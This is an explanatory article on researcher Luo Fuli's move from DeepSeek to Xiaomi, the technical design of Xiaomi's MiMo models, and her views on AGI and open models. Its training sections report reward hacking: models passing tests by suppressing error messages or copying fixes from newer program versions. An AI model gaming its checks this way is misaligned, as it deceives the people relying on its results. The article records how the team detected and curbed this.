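# Luo Fuli's move from DeepSeek to Xiaomi and her leadership of the MiMo team

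## How Luo Fuli moved from DeepSeek to Xiaomi, 2024 to 2025

Luo Fuli (罗福莉, born 1995) is a Chinese AI researcher who leads MiMo, the Xiaomi team that builds the company's large language models, which are also called MiMo. Before that she worked at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company under the quantitative investment firm High-Flyer, where she contributed to DeepSeek-V2, a language model released in May 2024. Xiaomi, which sells phones, household devices and cars, launched its first MiMo model in April 2025. Luo did not confirm that she worked at Xiaomi until November 2025, almost a year after the Chinese press first reported that Lei Jun, the company's founder and chief executive, was recruiting her. The press has described the months in between with more confidence than the documents support.

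A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and using every parameter for every token takes a lot of computation. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model avoids most of that computation. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that such a model has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, where an ordinary model has one. A router scores the experts for each token and picks the few with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the successor to V2, has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion per token, about one in eighteen.

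In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes late in training, a model produces answers and the training adjusts it towards those that score well. DeepSeek and Xiaomi both release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Each release generally comes with a technical report that lists the people who worked on the model, and these lists are some of the best evidence about Luo's move.

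### Her work before Xiaomi

Luo studied computer science at Beijing Normal University and took a master's degree in computational linguistics at Peking University. According to *Chinese 'AI genius girl' Luo Fuli asks media for peace* (Nhien, 2025), she published eight papers at ACL, the leading conference on language processing, two of them as lead author. She then joined DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, where she led the development of VECO, a model pre-trained on several languages. VECO became one of eight core models in AliceMind, Alibaba's collection of language models. In 2022 she moved to High-Flyer. She transferred to DeepSeek in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper.

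DeepSeek-V2 drew attention because it was cheap to run. Part of the saving came from a variant of mixture of experts that splits the experts into smaller ones and reserves a few "shared" experts for every token. The rest came from using less memory. To write its next token, a model uses stored numbers, known as keys and values, for all the tokens before it, and in a long text this store becomes very large. V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector and stores that instead. In a conventional model with *n* attention heads of dimension *d* and *l* layers, the store grows by 2*ndl* numbers per token. Wang and Kantarcioglu put the figure for V2 at 4.5*dl*, about a fourteenth of that for a conventional model with 32 heads. According to Nhien, Luo pointed out that V2 ranked among the world's best models in Chinese at a fraction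 of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.

The published record doesn't show how much of this was Luo's own work. Newspapers call her a "key" or "core" developer of V2, and she may well have been, but large teams build DeepSeek's models. The appendix to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists her among well over 100 people under research and engineering alone, in alphabetical order by first name.

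### The reports of December 2024

The same appendix contains the first hard evidence that she had left. DeepSeek published the V3 report on 27 December 2024, and in the list an asterisk follows the name Fuli Luo and those of nine other researchers. In a note, DeepSeek says the asterisk denotes people "who have departed from our team". The evidence is hard to dismiss because it is her former employer's own statement, made in passing in a document about something else. It does not give the day she left, the reason, or where she went.

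Press reports in the same weeks named Xiaomi as her destination. One of the earliest datable reports appeared on 29 December, when the financial news site Wallstreetcn reprinted an article from a Chinese AI outlet whose name the translation gives as New Intelligence. *Lei Jun's annual salary of tens of millions* (2024) names no source for the offer, introducing it with "It is reported that". The article is also inconsistent about whether Luo had been hired. In one passage she "has become an important candidate" for the job, and a few paragraphs later Lei has "personally recruited" her. It calls her a core researcher of V3, the model whose report lists her among those who had left DeepSeek.

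TMTPost's *Xiaomi CEO Offers Multi-Million Salary to Recruit 95-Generation AI Genius* (2024), published on 30 December, mentions that media outlets had reported the offer before DeepSeek released V3. The first report therefore probably appeared at least a few days earlier, but TMTPost does not name the outlets. It says Luo "will join" Xiaomi's AI Lab and lead a large-model team. Wang's *Recruiting a "post-95 genius girl," Lei Jun aims to create miracles* (2024), published the same day, treats the recruitment as done.

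International coverage added very little evidence. The South China Morning Post reported the offer on 31 January 2025, citing Chinese media, and Asia Business Daily cited the South China Morning Post three days later. Because later reports repeated earlier ones, the number of outlets carrying the story could make it look well confirmed. Asia Business Daily also said Luo had reportedly not yet accepted the offer, which conflicts with the December reports. A year later, Wallstreetcn's *Post-95 "AI genius" Luo Fuli's debut* (2025), which credits the Securities Times, likewise described her as still considering the offer at the time.

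### How much was the offer?

The salary figure varies widely between English versions, mostly, it seems, because of translation. Tech Buzz China's *LUO Fuli (罗福莉)* (2026) reproduces a headline containing the Chinese phrase, 千万年薪. 年薪 means annual salary. 千万 is literally "thousand ten-thousands", or ten million, since Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand. Without a "one" in front, the phrase often gives only a rough size, like "a seven-figure salary" in English. A translator who wants to keep that vagueness may write "tens of millions", but in English that implies twenty million or more, which Chinese would normally express as 数千万.

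Reports differ on the salary Xiaomi offered Luo. Asia Business Daily and The Standard's *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomis large model team* give ten million yuan (about $1.4 million), which The Standard converts to HK$10.92 million. Nhien and Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025) give "tens of millions of yuan". Others are less specific. Wang describes a salary "in the millions", and Liang and Chen use "multi-million yuan" in their headline, *Xiaomi pursues young AI talent with multi-million yuan salary offer*. Tech Buzz China also writes "multi-million-yuan" but explains this as a high six-figure sum in dollars, which would be less than ten million yuan. The clearest sign of a translation problem is in the 2025 Wallstreetcn article, which has "ten million yuan" in the headline and "tens of millions" in the text.

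Ten million yuan is the best reading of what the Chinese press reported, but it is unconfirmed that Lei offered it. In February 2025 Xiaomi had not officially responded, according to The Standard's *Former DeepSeek employee Luo Fuli pleads for peace amid media attention*, and Xiaomi, Lei and Luo have not publicly confirmed a figure since. Even if the offer was real, Luo may have eventually accepted a different sum, and reports of this kind rarely separate salary from shares or bonuses.

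### A year of indirect evidence

By February 2025 the attention had spread to Luo's family and former teachers. On 18 February she posted on the messaging service WeChat, asking for it to stop. She wrote that she had never been a prodigy and wanted only to do "difficult and right" things (Tech Buzz China's translation) in peace. She does not mention DeepSeek or Xiaomi in the published passages.

On the same day, news spread on the social network Weibo that Luo had started a new job. The Standard traces this to a relative, who did not name the company. Some reports also had the relative saying that Luo left DeepSeek in 2025, which conflicts with the asterisk in the V3 report. The V3 report deserves more weight because it is a contemporaneous document from her employer, while the relative's remark is second-hand. The two accounts may still be compatible. The asterisk marks departure from the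 team, and Luo could have stopped work in December and stayed on the payroll into the new year, though no published source shows that this happened.

Reports also circulated that Xiaomi's internal staff records did not list her. Even if accurate, they are weak evidence that she had not joined, because Xiaomi could equally have chosen to keep her out of a directory that thousands of colleagues could search.

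Xiaomi released its first model, MiMo-7B, that spring. LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) names about sixty contributors, 21 of them as core contributors, and Luo is not among them. She may have had no part in the model, but the list cannot prove this because Xiaomi never claimed it was complete. It opens with thanks to all contributors, "including those not listed in the paper", though acknowledgements often contain a line like this and it need not refer to anyone in particular.

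In October 2025, however, a group from Xiaomi and Peking University published *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on mixture-of-experts models. It lists Luo as the last of seven authors and as one of two corresponding authors, a position that usually goes to whoever supervised the work. The October version gave her affiliation as "Independent Researcher", and a later version lists her under LLM Core, Xiaomi.

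Five of Luo's six co-authors have a Xiaomi affiliation, and all five appear in the MiMo-7B contributor list, four of them as core contributors. By the autumn, then, Luo was working closely with the people who had built Xiaomi's first model, in what looks like a senior role. It seems more likely that she already had an arrangement with Xiaomi, given how soon the announcement followed, but she might have supervised the paper with her old university while she was between employers. She took her master's degree at Peking University, where the sixth co-author, Zhifang Sui, and three of the five Xiaomi co-authors are also affiliated.

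Luo made that announcement on 12 November 2025 in a post on X, which said she was at Xiaomi but was mostly about AI moving from language into the physical world (Ngo, 2025, *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*). The Chinese version reads 我正在Xiaomi MiMo ("I am at Xiaomi MiMo"), with no date, and The Standard noted that she did not disclose when she had joined. On 17 December she presented a new model at a Xiaomi conference, her first public appearance for the company. *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (TMTPost, 2025) describes her there as head of the MiMo team.

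Many later accounts treat the announcement as her first day. Tech Buzz China wrote in its profile that she joined in November 2025. When Xiaomi promoted her in September 2026, the news portal ifeng (凤凰网) wrote in the headline of *31岁罗福莉入职小米仅10个月 晋升22级触达职级天花板* (2026) that she had been at the company for "only ten months". Ifeng counted from the November announcement, so the figure is not independent evidence of when she started.

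### Why the gap?

The most popular explanation is a non-compete agreement, which bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set period. Pandaily wrote that the "independent researcher" label was widely seen as a transition under such an agreement. The timing is plausible, since Chinese law allows these clauses to run for up to two years after a job ends, and at least ten and a half months passed between Luo's departure from DeepSeek and her announcement. A non-compete would explain both the label and its replacement by a Xiaomi affiliation in the later version.

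However, no contract, court filing or statement by DeepSeek, Xiaomi or Luo has surfaced to support this explanation. It also does not fit the October paper well. A clause strict enough to keep Luo off Xiaomi's staff would presumably also make it unwise for her to supervise research with Xiaomi's model team and publish it under her own name, where DeepSeek's researchers would certainly read it. Perhaps the clause had just expired, or DeepSeek did not mind, but either possibility requires a further assumption.

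Luo may have taken her time accepting Xiaomi's offer. Reports that she had not accepted it by early 2025 support this, as does her absence from the MiMo-7B list. However, her relative mentioned in February that she had a new job. If the relative was right and the job was not at Xiaomi, Luo must have had another employer for part of the year, and none has been identified.

It is also possible that the unnamed company was Xiaomi all along and that Luo kept quiet because she wanted to be left alone. Her February post makes that motive credible. On this view, the missing name in the spring report and the October label were both deliberate. The revised affiliation supports this slightly, because authors by convention list the institution where they did the work, and the work on that paper predates the announcement. But many authors instead list their current employer when they revise.

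These explanations can overlap. Luo could have accepted an offer in principle, waited for a contract to expire, and preferred to stay silent in any case. The evidence is not enough to determine which explanations are correct, though the non-compete explanation in particular is often presented as fact.

The documents establish that Luo had left DeepSeek's team by 27 December 2024, that she was a corresponding author on research with Xiaomi's model team by October 2025, and that she was at Xiaomi by 12 November. Xiaomi probably approached her in late 2024, since the reports correctly named the company and the job eleven months before she confirmed the move. She probably also began working with the MiMo team before the announcement. Her pay and the terms on which she left DeepSeek are unknown. She could have started at Xiaomi at any time from the first weeks of 2025 to November.

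## What Luo Fuli's team has built at Xiaomi, and how it works

The October 2025 paper that first publicly linked Luo to Xiaomi's research addresses a problem with training mixture-of-experts models, which can improve for a while during reinforcement learning and then collapse. In it, Ma and colleagues traced much of the problem to the router and proposed a fix called Rollout Routing Replay (R3). The MiMo team used R3 to train MiMo-V2-Flash in 2025 and was still using it for MiMo-V2.6 in 2026.

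### Rollout Routing Replay

Reinforcement learning on a large model usually involves two programs, one that generates answers and one that uses them to work out how to change the model. Both run the same model, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and the rounding depends on the order in which a program adds them, so the two programs get very slightly different results. In a dense model, which has no experts to choose between, small differences mostly stay small. In a model with experts, a router has to include each expert or leave it out, so a small difference can change which experts are used.

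Suppose a router picks two of four experts, and the generating software scores experts A, B, C and D at 2.000, 1.001, 1.000 and 0.200. The router picks A and B. In the training software, rounding puts B at 1.000 and C at 1.001, so the router picks A and C. The model weights the chosen experts by the exponentials of their scores, so A contributes about 73% of the layer's output and the second expert about 27%. Changing two scores by one thousandth therefore changes which expert contributes that 27%, which affects every later layer.

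Such flips were common. Ma and colleagues generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, and ran the same text through the training software. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When the routing differs, the training software adjusts experts that were not used to generate the answer and miscalculates how likely the model was to give it.

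R3 records which experts the generating software chose and makes the training software use the same ones. The weight of expert *i* becomes

*g*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if the generating software chose expert *i* and 0 if it did not, and *s*ᵢ is the score in the training software. In the example, *m* is 1 for A and B, so the training software weights them using its own scores of 2.000 and 1.000, and C drops out. Because the scores still come from the training software, training can still adjust the router. An earlier form of routing replay copied the choices from one stage of training to the next, which did nothing about the mismatch with the generating software.

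The researchers measured the gap between the two programs with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. R3 halved the divergence, from 1.5 to 0.75 thousandths. The figure for Qwen3-8B, a dense model, was 0.64 thousandths, but that model is also much smaller, so the comparison is rough.

The effect on training was larger. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, generates several answers to each problem and scores each one against the group's average. In one setting, plain GRPO's average score on four sets of maths problems peaked at 62.23 at step 55, and training collapsed at step 60. With R3, the score peaked at 71.83 at step 165, and training had not collapsed when the run ended at step 180, so much of the gap probably comes from the extra training that stability allowed.

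GSPO, which weighs the probability of a whole answer instead of each token separately, did not collapse in these experiments. GRPO with R3 beat it by 1.29 points, 68.05 to 66.76, but each figure is the best checkpoint of a single run, picked on the test problems themselves, so a lead that small could be noise. The evidence that R3 prevents collapse is much stronger. That result also held on a software engineering task and on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small relative of the model Luo had worked on, and R3 slowed training by only 3.45%.

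Wenhan Ma, the first author, did the work during an internship at Xiaomi, with Luo and Zhifang Sui as corresponding authors.

### From V2-Flash to V2.5-Pro

Xiaomi has released four generations of large models since Luo confirmed her move.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 309 billion | 15 billion | 256,000 |
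| MiMo-V2-Pro | March 2026 | over 1 trillion | 42 billion | 1 million |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 1 million |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 1 million |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | September 2026 | 310 billion | 15 billion | 1 million |

DeepSeek-V2 reduced memory use by compressing each token's keys and values. Xiaomi's team instead limited how much text most of V2-Flash's layers attend to. According to LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), 39 of the model's 48 layers attend only to the most recent 128 tokens, and the other nine attend to the whole text. For long texts, this cuts the memory needed for keys and values by nearly a factor of six.

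Windows that short had tended to hurt performance. Attention weights normally add up to one, so a layer has to attend to something even when nothing in its window is useful. V2-Flash adds a learned number to the denominator, a technique taken from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so the weights can add up to less than one. In trials on a smaller model, a 128-token window without this number scored 54.9 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 57.3 for a model with full attention in every layer. Adding the number raised the score to 58.3. Surprisingly, a 128-token window also beat a 512-token one on long texts. The team guesses that a very short window makes the windowed layers focus on nearby text and leaves everything distant to the full-attention layers. It calls its exploration of the design preliminary.

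The other main novelty is a method used in the last stage of training, which Xiaomi calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Improving a model at one skill often makes it worse at another, so the team first trained separate specialist models, mostly by reinforcement learning, and then used them as teachers. The final model generates its own answers and receives a reward of log(*p*/*q*) for each token, where *p* is the probability assigned to the token by the teacher for that subject and *q* is the model's own. The reward is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the model does. The resulting model beat its best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, but scored 6.3 points lower on one that tests web research.

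Xiaomi measured V2-Flash at 73.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has more than twice as many parameters, scored 73.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%. V2-Flash's small size limited its factual knowledge. Before the final stages of training, it scored 20.6 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 35.3 for the much larger Kimi K2.

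Xiaomi released V2-Pro in March 2026, after testing it anonymously under the name Hunter Alpha. V2-Pro kept the mixture of short and full attention, more than tripled the total size and extended the input to a million tokens. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked it eighth in the world and second among Chinese models, according to Xiaomi. Xiaomi also released V2-Omni, which handles text, images and speech, and V2-TTS, a speech generator it trained on over 100 million hours of data.

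V2.5-Pro followed a month later and was about the same size, but its training changed to concentrate on long software tasks and on managing memory over hundreds or thousands of tool calls (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*). Xiaomi released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. As a demonstration, Xiaomi had it write a complete compiler from a programming course. The model took 4.3 hours and 672 tool calls, and its compiler passed all 233 hidden tests.

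The compiler is a poor guide to V2.5-Pro's general ability because it is a single task that Xiaomi chose, and solutions to course projects often end up in training data. The team later ran the model on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks published in 2026, and it solved 19%. It scored 1.5% on version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

### V2.6 and the public training runs

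Those two scores come from LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), where the new Pro model reaches 71.9% and 34.9%. The team presents V2.6 mainly as an effort to scale up reinforcement learning. Training ran for 30 steps. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. This training took under six days and cost about $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash, not counting the earlier stages.

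Those earlier stages appear to have contributed more than the reinforcement learning. V2.6-Pro already solved 58.4% of DeepSWE when the reinforcement learning began and 72.6% when it ended, so about three quarters of the improvement over V2.5-Pro came earlier, from a new base model and extra training on examples of agents at work. The reinforcement learning still produced a large gain, 14 points in six days, and the improvement extended to software the model hadn't practised with. In a related experiment, the team trained on four simple harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context) and tested on three others, including Claude Code and Codex. The average score on those three rose from about 50% to 66%.

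The method grades attempts more finely than ordinary GRPO, which gives the same score to every attempt that passes a task's tests. If four of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The V2.6 team had a grading agent compare the attempts and mark down clumsy solutions. If it halves the scores of two of the four passes, the total for passing attempts falls from 3 to 2.25. The method then multiplies all four scores by 4/3 to restore the total, so the better solutions end up with +1 and the worse ones with +0.5. The team found that without such grading, models increasingly passed the tests by using hacks such as suppressing error messages.

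The router caused trouble again, this time with a problem that R3 does not address. When the team let training adjust the router, it sent more and more tokens to a few experts. Within 20 steps, the busiest expert in one layer was handling 16 times the average load, up from six times, and the share of nearly idle experts had grown from 0.5% to 22%. Putting the original router back into the trained model restored the balance and left its benchmark scores unchanged, so the fault lay in the router, not the experts. The team froze the router for the full run. It also kept R3, because a frozen router can still switch between nearly tied experts when the two programs round differently.

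Cheating was another problem. When asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program, early models sometimes downloaded a newer version and copied the fix. The team cut off network access, deleted later versions from the files, and had a dedicated agent look for remaining loopholes until it found none. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final runs. The true rate could be higher because the team counted only what its own checks detected.

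Xiaomi publicly livestreamed the two runs, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026). This is unusual, and it makes the results a little more credible, because a company that shows its training curves live cannot quietly discard a bad run and report a better one. The team also published the log and described the interruptions, which included faulty GPU memory and a grader that lost its network connection. Outsiders could not check the scores, though, because Xiaomi ran the tests.

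Most comparisons with rival models come from Xiaomi, and the results are mixed. V2.6-Pro beat Claude Opus 5 by 53.1 to 50.3 on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, but trailed it by 34.9 to 49.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, V2.6-Pro scored 47.9 against 78.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Independent testing supports the claim that V2.6-Pro was a leading open-weight model. Franzen reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 46 on its Intelligence Index, the highest score of any open-weight model at its release. The best DeepSeek model in that comparison scored 39. By 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, according to Sebastian Raschka's calculation from Artificial Analysis scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

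Luo has already announced a successor, MiMo-V3. Its new architecture will be built around HySparse2, an attention design meant to reduce the cost of processing long inputs, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026). V3 was probably still unreleased on 21 October. That day, Xiaomi withdrew the V2.5 models from its paid service and moved customers to V2.6, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026).

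### Luo's part in the work

The technical reports for V2-Flash and V2.6 both list Luo as a core contributor and the only corresponding author. The V2.6 report lists nearly 150 names, about 80 of them core contributors, and does not show who did what. Wenhan Ma, the former intern behind R3, is a core contributor to both models.

The team's papers on individual methods are more informative about her role. Luo is the last author of the R3 paper and of papers on multi-teacher distillation, the grading method in V2.6, and CodeMidas, a system that turns existing code into training tasks. That position suggests she supervised all four projects. She isn't listed on the team's paper about its image encoder, so the team evidently doesn't add her name to every paper automatically.

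She also seems to set the direction. According to DIGITIMES, she named three priorities when V2-Flash came out: better coding and tool use, agents that reason together, and more stable reinforcement learning. V2.6 follows the first and third closely. All this fits a research leader who chooses problems and supervises the people solving them. No published evidence shows that she invented any particular technique herself, though such evidence rarely exists for the head of a large team.

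Luo runs MiMo as a flat organisation of about 100 people, with a target of 100 exchanges a day with an AI agent. The target measures how much people use the tools, not what they get out of them. Some of V2.6's training tasks began as programming requests from Xiaomi employees, so heavy use of agents inside the company could also supply material for the next model.

Luo estimates that work which would have taken 40 weeks now takes three or four. No outside measurement supports this speed-up of ten times or more. The release dates do not show such a large change, since the four generations came out at intervals of roughly three, one and five months. But release dates are a crude check, because later models may have involved more work and agents cannot do much to shorten a training run that is waiting for computers to finish. Her estimate could be accurate for some projects without being a good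 measure of the team's overall pace.

Xiaomi reorganised in July 2026. In September, the month of the V2.6 release, it promoted Luo to level 22, the company's highest job grade according to Ifeng's headline.

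## What Luo Fuli says about AGI, open models and risk

Luo announced her job in a November 2025 post that was mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the English version, which Ngo quotes, she wrote that intelligence would "inevitably evolve from language to the physical world". This would unlock "spatial intelligence", which she linked to perception, reasoning and action and called "essential for true AGI". The Chinese version ends with the team striving "toward the AGI in our hearts", in Tech Buzz China's translation, though the Chinese phrase, 我们心目中的AGI, is closer to "AGI as we picture it". Luo evidently had her own idea of AGI, but spatial intelligence is the only requirement she gives for it in the post.

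She gave her reasons five weeks later, at Xiaomi's partner conference. She said more computing power and data had given models a better grasp of how people think, but most users were still reluctant to trust them with really complex tasks. She wanted agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) to finish jobs instead of answering questions. For that they would need memory, planning, perception and a "physical model" of the world. TMTPost reporter zhangxinyue (2025) quotes her in *Xiaomi Unveils Fast, Low-Cost AI Model* as saying that models can solve Olympiad problems or imitate Shakespeare "but fail to grasp basic concepts like gravity".

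### The argument from evolution

In the same talk, according to Digitimes' *Xiaomi unveils MiMo-V2-Flash open-source model to enhance human-car-home ecosystem*, Luo compared language models with living things and said the models were evolving in reverse, with language first and the physical world later. To get from there to a conclusion about AGI, the argument needs four premises:

1. In evolution, perception and action came long before language.
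2. Language models learn language first.
3. A system that skips perception and action will not come to understand the physical world.
4. General intelligence requires that understanding.

The first premise is true and the second is roughly true, though many models now also learn from images and sound. The fourth is close to what she wrote in November. The third is the weakest, and the comparison with evolution does little to support it. Animals had to start with perception and action because they had no text to learn from, whereas a language model starts with an enormous written record by people who could already see and move, which contains a good deal about objects and forces.

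Her gravity example needs a charitable reading, because language models can solve textbook problems about falling bodies. She presumably meant something more practical, such as predicting how a stack of plates will topple or how hard a robot should grip a cup. People rarely write such things down, so the third premise is plausible in these cases.

The best counterargument to Luo is the progress that agents, including her own team's, have made since. MiMo's flagship model became much better at long programming tasks between its April and September 2026 versions. The September model also accepts images and sound, so it isn't a clean test of what text alone can do, but its reinforcement learning took place in software. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error and tries again, which is a form of action and perception. Perhaps a model mainly needs an environment that responds to its actions,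 whether or not that environment is physical.

None of this shows that a coding agent could clear a table. Whether that matters depends on the fourth premise, which depends on the definition of AGI. Judging distances and handling objects matter if AGI must cover the full range of human abilities, but they are mostly irrelevant if it only has to do the work that people do at a computer.

### Self-improvement

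In early 2026 Luo became absorbed in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework by Peter Steinberger. *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, an unsigned and apparently machine-written summary of an interview she gave that April, says that she first used it from two to six in the morning over the Lunar New Year and spent $1,000 on the first day. She then tried it with weaker models, including a small one meant to run on a device, and found that the framework made up for many of their shortcomings.

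In March she joined a round table at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing with Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin and Zhipu chief executive Zhang Peng. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports in *“AI才女”罗福莉直播展示“钞能力”* that she called OpenClaw a revolutionary event. She also said that the most important thing for AGI in the coming year would be "self-evolution" (自进化).

She meant a strong model, inside an agent framework, that keeps improving its own solutions under constraints a computer can verify. If the task is to make a program faster, for example, the agent proposes a change, a test checks whether the program still works, a timer shows whether it is faster, and the agent builds on the changes that pass. Luo predicted that within one to two years such systems would speed up scientific research exponentially and explore the unknown as top scientists do.

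Much of science is harder to verify than a program's speed. An experiment in biology can take months, and an agent has no test for whether a theory is worth pursuing. Verification can also fail in software. MiMo's models learned to pass tests with hacks, and a system that improves itself against a flawed test will get better at exploiting the flaw.

Luo seems to expect self-evolution to reach her own job. According to lzwjava's page *AI's Self-Evolution Threatens Work*, she said in the April interview that she had thought her work was too creative to reduce to a workflow, but had found that it wasn't. She then asked whether a model could train a stronger model, and expected this within a year or two. The page is an AI-generated summary, so its wording is unreliable, but the timescale matches what she said in March.

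In June, Luo spoke at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was drawing attention for its coding and agent abilities. She called the model an interim-stage product, according to KrASIA's *Xiaomi’s Luo Fuli says Claude Fable 5 is an interim step*.

The MiMo team describes V2.6, its September release, as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help further. Parts of that loop exist, since agents did some of the grading and checking during V2.6's training, but people chose the design and worked out what had gone wrong with the router. A good test of whether the improvement is recursive will be whether V2.6 speeds up work on its successor more than V2.5 sped up work on V2.6.

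### The two-year forecast

Luo made her best-known prediction in the three-and-a-half-hour April interview, saying that AGI could arrive within two years, or by April 2028. She put current progress at about 20% and said it could reach 60 to 70% by the end of 2026. traeai's *138. 对罗福莉3.5小时访谈* (2026) identifies the interview as episode 138 of the journalist Zhang Xiaojun's business podcast, dated 24 April.

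*Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed* and The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* both report the percentages without explaining what they measure, so nobody can check whether progress has reached 60%. The figures could refer to the share of human tasks that AI can do or the share of research problems that remain. More likely, since they are round numbers from a conversation, they express a general sense of how far the field has come.

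Going from 20% in late April to between 60 and 70% in December means gaining five or six points a month. At that pace, the rest would take another five to eight months and AGI would arrive between about May and August 2027, well before her deadline. Either "within two years" was a cautious outer limit, or she expects the last third to go more slowly. A slowdown would be odd because, according to the same summary, she thinks agents will first absorb human intelligence and then bootstrap themselves, which should make the final stretch faster.

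### Did her view change?

In November Luo thought AGI required a move into the physical world. In April she expected it within two years, through agents that work mostly in software. These positions are compatible if she thinks self-improving agents will do much of the research that robots and machine perception still need. The physical part would then come last, which could also explain a slower final third. She may also have meant something narrower by "AGI" in April than by "true AGI" in November, or she may have stopped believing that the physical world is essential.

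Some evidence suggests a real change in her views. In November she had put perception at the centre of her account. *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed* reports that by April she doubted that a model gains much intelligence from learning to see and hear, because an agent can call on other models for that. Xiaomi's emphasis moved in the same direction. In *From Thinking to Doing*, a company talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in July, Zhang said the central question was now whether a model "can operate as a reliable agent" over thousands of steps. In September Luo wrote that the team had spent nearly half a year on the single question of how far reinforcement learning could go. In a follow-up essay, according to 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), she said that V2.6 had posed greater research and engineering challenges than DeepSeek's R1.

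On the other side, she repeated in April that AI must move from language towards the physical world, according to lzwjava's summary. This is weak evidence because the line may not come from the interview. It is very close to her November post, and the summary lists an encyclopedia profile of her among its references.

Her audiences could explain some of the difference. The December talk was for partners of a company that sells phones, cars and household appliances, who had an interest in AI that can handle the physical world. The April interview came out the same month Xiaomi released V2.5-Pro, a model for long software tasks. Her emphasis clearly moved from the physical world to self-improvement, but it is less clear that she gave up the physical requirement. The interpretation that fits her statements with the fewest assumptions is that she expects it to be met last.

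### Her case for open models

At the December conference, Luo also argued for releasing models openly. She called open source "the only way to achieve the popularization of AGI", as translated by the brokerage site Longport, and said it would let all human wisdom evolve together. She said Chinese open models were at least three years behind the best closed ones when she entered the field in 2020, and that the gap was now only a few months.

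"The only way" is too strong, because a company can also spread a closed model widely by making it cheap or free. Open weights also reach fewer people directly than the phrase suggests. Even at four bits per parameter, MiMo-V2.6-Pro takes up about 510 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most people who use such a model will use it through a paid service.

Openness does let many companies offer that service and compete on price, and it prevents any single company from withdrawing the model from everyone. Price matters a good deal here, as 凤凰网 reports that V2.6-Pro cost $0.13 per task and the closed Grok 4.7 cost $3.74, though both had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index.

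The estimates below support her claim about the lag fairly well. Some compare countries and others compare open models with closed ones, but these comparisons overlap because the best open models are now mostly Chinese.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Luo, December 2025 | Chinese open models and the best closed ones | A few months |
| Luo, April 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | Two to three months |
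| Kai-Fu Lee | Chinese and American models | About three to 12 months, averaging six |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023 | Four to 14 months, averaging seven |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model and best public closed one | About three months |

Luo's April figure, reported in traeai's news digest *早报* (2026), was optimistic. It is shorter than any gap that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found in its comparison. But the same digest reported DeepSeek's release of V4, which may have narrowed the gap, and Raschka's December calculation is close to her number. Her figure of three years for 2020 is harder to check because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023.

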